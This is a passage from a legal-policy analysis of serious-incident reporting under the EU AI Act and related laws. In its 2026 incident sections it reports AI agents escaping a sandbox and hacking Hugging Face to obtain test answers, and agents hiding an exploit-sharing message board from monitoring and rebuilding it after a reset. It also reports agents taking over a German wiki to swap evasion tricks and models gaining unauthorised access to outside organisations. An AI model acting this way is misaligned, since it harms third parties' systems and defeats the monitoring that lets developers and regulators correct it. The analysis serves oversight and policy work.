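Microsoft also opposed a requirement to monitor how people use systems built on a model, including whether they break the usage restrictions. The final Code keeps such monitoring as one method among several. Monitoring matters for malicious use because a company that does not look for violations will rarely learn of a crime in time to report it. Microsoft did not ask the drafters to exclude crimes from the definition of a serious incident.

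Twelve digital-sector associations objected more generally that the March draft's reporting obligations were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. By contrast, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil-society group, warned that the draft was moving away from the Act's spirit of transparency. Its main concern was how little providers would have to disclose.

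There is a good argument for collecting near misses, because a failed attack can reveal the same weakness as a successful one without harming anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and lists finding new risks and testing safeguards among the uses of incident data. But the paper also says there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, which lends some support to Microsoft's complaint about unclear scope.

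Companies already publish some of this information voluntarily. In a late-2025 index, the Future of Life Institute listed regular reports by Anthropic and OpenAI on malicious use of their models. But it found no public information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at either company, or at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The index also described a Chinese rule more explicit than anything in the AI Act. Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities.

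### Threats to life under the Digital Services Act

The closest EU equivalent to a duty to report criminals is in another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime, including a future one, that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the Member State concerned. If it cannot tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency. Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they are hosting services, which store information provided by users at the users' request. A chatbot that saves conversations and uploaded files arguably does this, at least for what the user writes. Others could object that storage is incidental to generating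 answers, and that the answers do not come from the user. The question is unsettled, but the first argument seems better for a message in which a user describes a planned killing. Article 18 could then require the provider to inform the police when Article 55 requires no report because nobody has yet been harmed.

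## What did the incidents of 2026 show about when a report is owed?

The best-documented incidents of 2026 had no human attacker. In each, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing every step, did things on other people's computers that OpenAI or Anthropic had not intended. The incidents help show how much harm a report requires and how the procedure works, but they are only indirect evidence about malicious use. No report to the AI Office about a human criminal appears to be public, though the office may have received some, because providers' reports are confidential.

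### OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. It had switched off its usual filters against dangerous hacking for the test and kept the models in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability and then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

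Two OpenAI employees gave more details at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Küsters summarises their talk in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The agents had turned an internal tool for distributing code into a message board, where they shared working exploits. The monitoring system meant to detect such behaviour missed it, and an unrelated outage brought it to light about two months later. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days of its reset.

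OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026). The date of the report is not public. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

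The most plausible ground for the report is the Code of Practice's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches. The four harms in Article 3(49) are harder to establish, since the attack injured nobody and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited. The attack could have breached fundamental-rights obligations if the agents reached personal data, but public information doesn't establish whether they did.

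OpenAI thus reported an attack on somebody else's systems, which fits the wider reading of the five-day category, in which attacks committed with a model count. One company's decision does not settle the law, and OpenAI may have been cautious. But if a criminal had used a released OpenAI model for the same break-in, the company would have had less reason not to report it, because the damage would have been the same and OpenAI could not have argued that the Act exempts tests of unreleased models.

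### Anthropic finds three breaches in its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to suspend its own hacking tests and, on 23 July, to start reviewing 141,006 earlier test runs. Anthropic found six runs, across three incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

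Anthropic gave the Commission early notice, but whether it followed up with a formal incident report is not publicly known. As with Hugging Face, the most likely ground for requiring a report is a cybersecurity breach, which would apply only if the intrusions were serious enough.

The delay between April and July matters more for crimes. Since the Code's deadline runs only from when a company learns that its model was involved, a report in late July about an intrusion in April could still have been on time. A company that searches its old logs and finds that a customer hacked a business months ago would also have five days from the discovery. This gives companies a reason not to look, although Article 55 requires them to keep track of incidents.

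### OpenAI's agents occupy a German wiki

In the spring, thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages, swapping answers to test questions and tricks for evading their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Researchers revealed this on 4 September, and OpenAI, whose leadership had known for weeks, confirmed it a day later.

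Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the incident. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report on the hijacked site. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report it. The accounts may differ because Regnier's quoted words, "We have indeed received an incident report", do not name the incident, so he could have meant the report on Hugging Face. More outlets support Reuters' account, but they all seem to rely on Regnier's statement.

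If OpenAI reported the wiki hijacking, it may have done so late. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that whether it was filed "without undue delay" depends on that date. Regnier did say that companies should not treat incident reports as a box to tick and must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

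The legal ground for requiring a report is also unclear. The Next Web notes that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, classes the takeover as harm to property and disruption of an online community. But the OECD counts any actual harm, while the Act covers harm to property only if it is serious. If a person used a chatbot to flood the same site with spam, that might be a crime, but the chatbot's provider would probably not have to report it.

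OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning a model acted in ways its developer did not intend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But it followed its usual procedure for security incidents in the Hugging Face case. The Code has no deadline for misalignment itself, so how a company labels an event could affect whether anyone considers a report. Crimes could also go unconsidered if the staff who ban fraudsters' accounts never ask whether the fraud caused one of the listed harms.

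### OpenAI does not report RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. On 11 September independent researchers said publicly that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

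A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, though it concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a report is owed. It suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

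On the facts known so far, that reading is defensible. A failed attempt harms nobody and is at most a near miss, which does not require its own report. The same applies if a human customer tells an agent to attack the registry and the attack fails. But if OpenAI did report the wiki, harm cannot explain why it treated the two cases differently, since nobody has shown that either caused any.

### What the AI Office has asked

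The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, not only those behind these incidents, according to MLex (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The last topic is the most relevant to malicious use.

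Regnier took a sharper tone on 11 September. Asked about OpenAI's agents, he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October the office sent requests about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also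 asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced an investigation by 6 December.

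Even if investigations open, they may not clarify when a company has to report. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and Article 55 makes assessing risks a separate duty from reporting. The Commission could fine a company for that failure without deciding what a serious incident is.

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, two other civil-society groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to verify those claims. The events at DSEwiki and RubyGems illustrate the problem, because outside researchers exposed them, not the AI Office. The researchers could do so because the agents had left traces on public websites. A fraudster's conversations with a chatbot are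 private, so outsiders would have much less chance of noticing that a provider had failed to report.

### Does the research exemption apply?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "research, testing and development" of AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Küsters argues that this probably exempts the Hugging Face breach from the reporting duty, because the test was internal, the model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. He calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He notes that aviation has independent accident investigators who cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

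On that view, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident voluntarily, and another company could choose not to report a similar one. Küsters therefore wants the Commission to explain how providers should report incidents that occur during testing before release, whether in the Code of Practice, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism.

Others read the exemption more narrowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and acts in the real world. Article 2(8) partly supports this reading, since it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition well.

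The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption covered agents that break out of their test environments.

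Bastians and Herbosch take a position between these views. They argue that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The exemption ends when a model is placed on the market, so it gives little protection to a company testing a model it already sells. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, its part in the attack could have been enough to trigger the duty to report. A later attack by an unreleased model alone would not involve a model on the market, so it might not be reportable.

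Hugging Face is still not an easy case, because OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was internal and never released. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has also declined to say which model versions are available in the EU. The distinction between released and unreleased models is itself unclear. The Commission's guidelines count everything from one large pre-training run as a single model, so an unreleased version of a model already on sale might not be a separate model.

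For an entirely new model that the company has never released, Küsters has the stronger argument on the wording, because Article 2(8) makes the exemption depend on release rather than harm. The result is unsatisfactory, since the harm to an outsider is the same whether or not the model is on sale.

Criminals mostly use models that are already available, so the exemption will rarely matter for malicious use. The main exceptions are when an insider misuses an unreleased model or someone steals one. Theft would normally be a serious cybersecurity breach, but a provider could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply to a model it had never released.

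### Should companies report before harm occurs?

American state laws leave a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach clearly meets all of the conditions. An attack by a human criminal would not fit the fourth category, because that category is about models deceiving their developers.

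They propose that companies should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They also propose that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if nobody is harmed, and that the laws should cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Applied to malicious use, the principle would require a report on a customer who gets working instructions for a weapon but is arrested before using them. Article 55 does not require one, because none of the four harms has occurred.

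Arnold and Llerena also suggest ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Companies could put most events in periodic reports, and where a rapid report would interfere with the response to an incident, they could send a short notice first and the details later. The laws could let companies combine and anonymise reports, and would need clear confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets. A reporting duty could discourage companies from doing risk assessments if it covers only what those assessments find and no law sets a minimum standard for them.

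Confidential reports do not warn the public or other companies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that lawmakers should expand current laws so that the next incident becomes publicly known, whichever company it comes from. Article 55 requires companies to report to authorities, not to the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found the details of how it is used unclear.

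The software industry's main objection, which BSA raised about Article 73, is the volume of minor reports. This objection is stronger for malicious use than for escaped agents, because escapes are still rare enough for a company to describe each one. Requests for help with fraud or malware are routine on any large chatbot, and most lead to nothing. A duty to report every such request would overwhelm the AI Office and give it information about many people who had committed no crime.

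However, a regulator that only hears about large, separate events will miss patterns. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system fails on one occasion, when the effects of interactions between systems can build up over time. Harm from crime can build up in the same way, as in fraud with many small losses. Periodic, anonymised figures on attempted misuse would show such a pattern without a separate report on every user.
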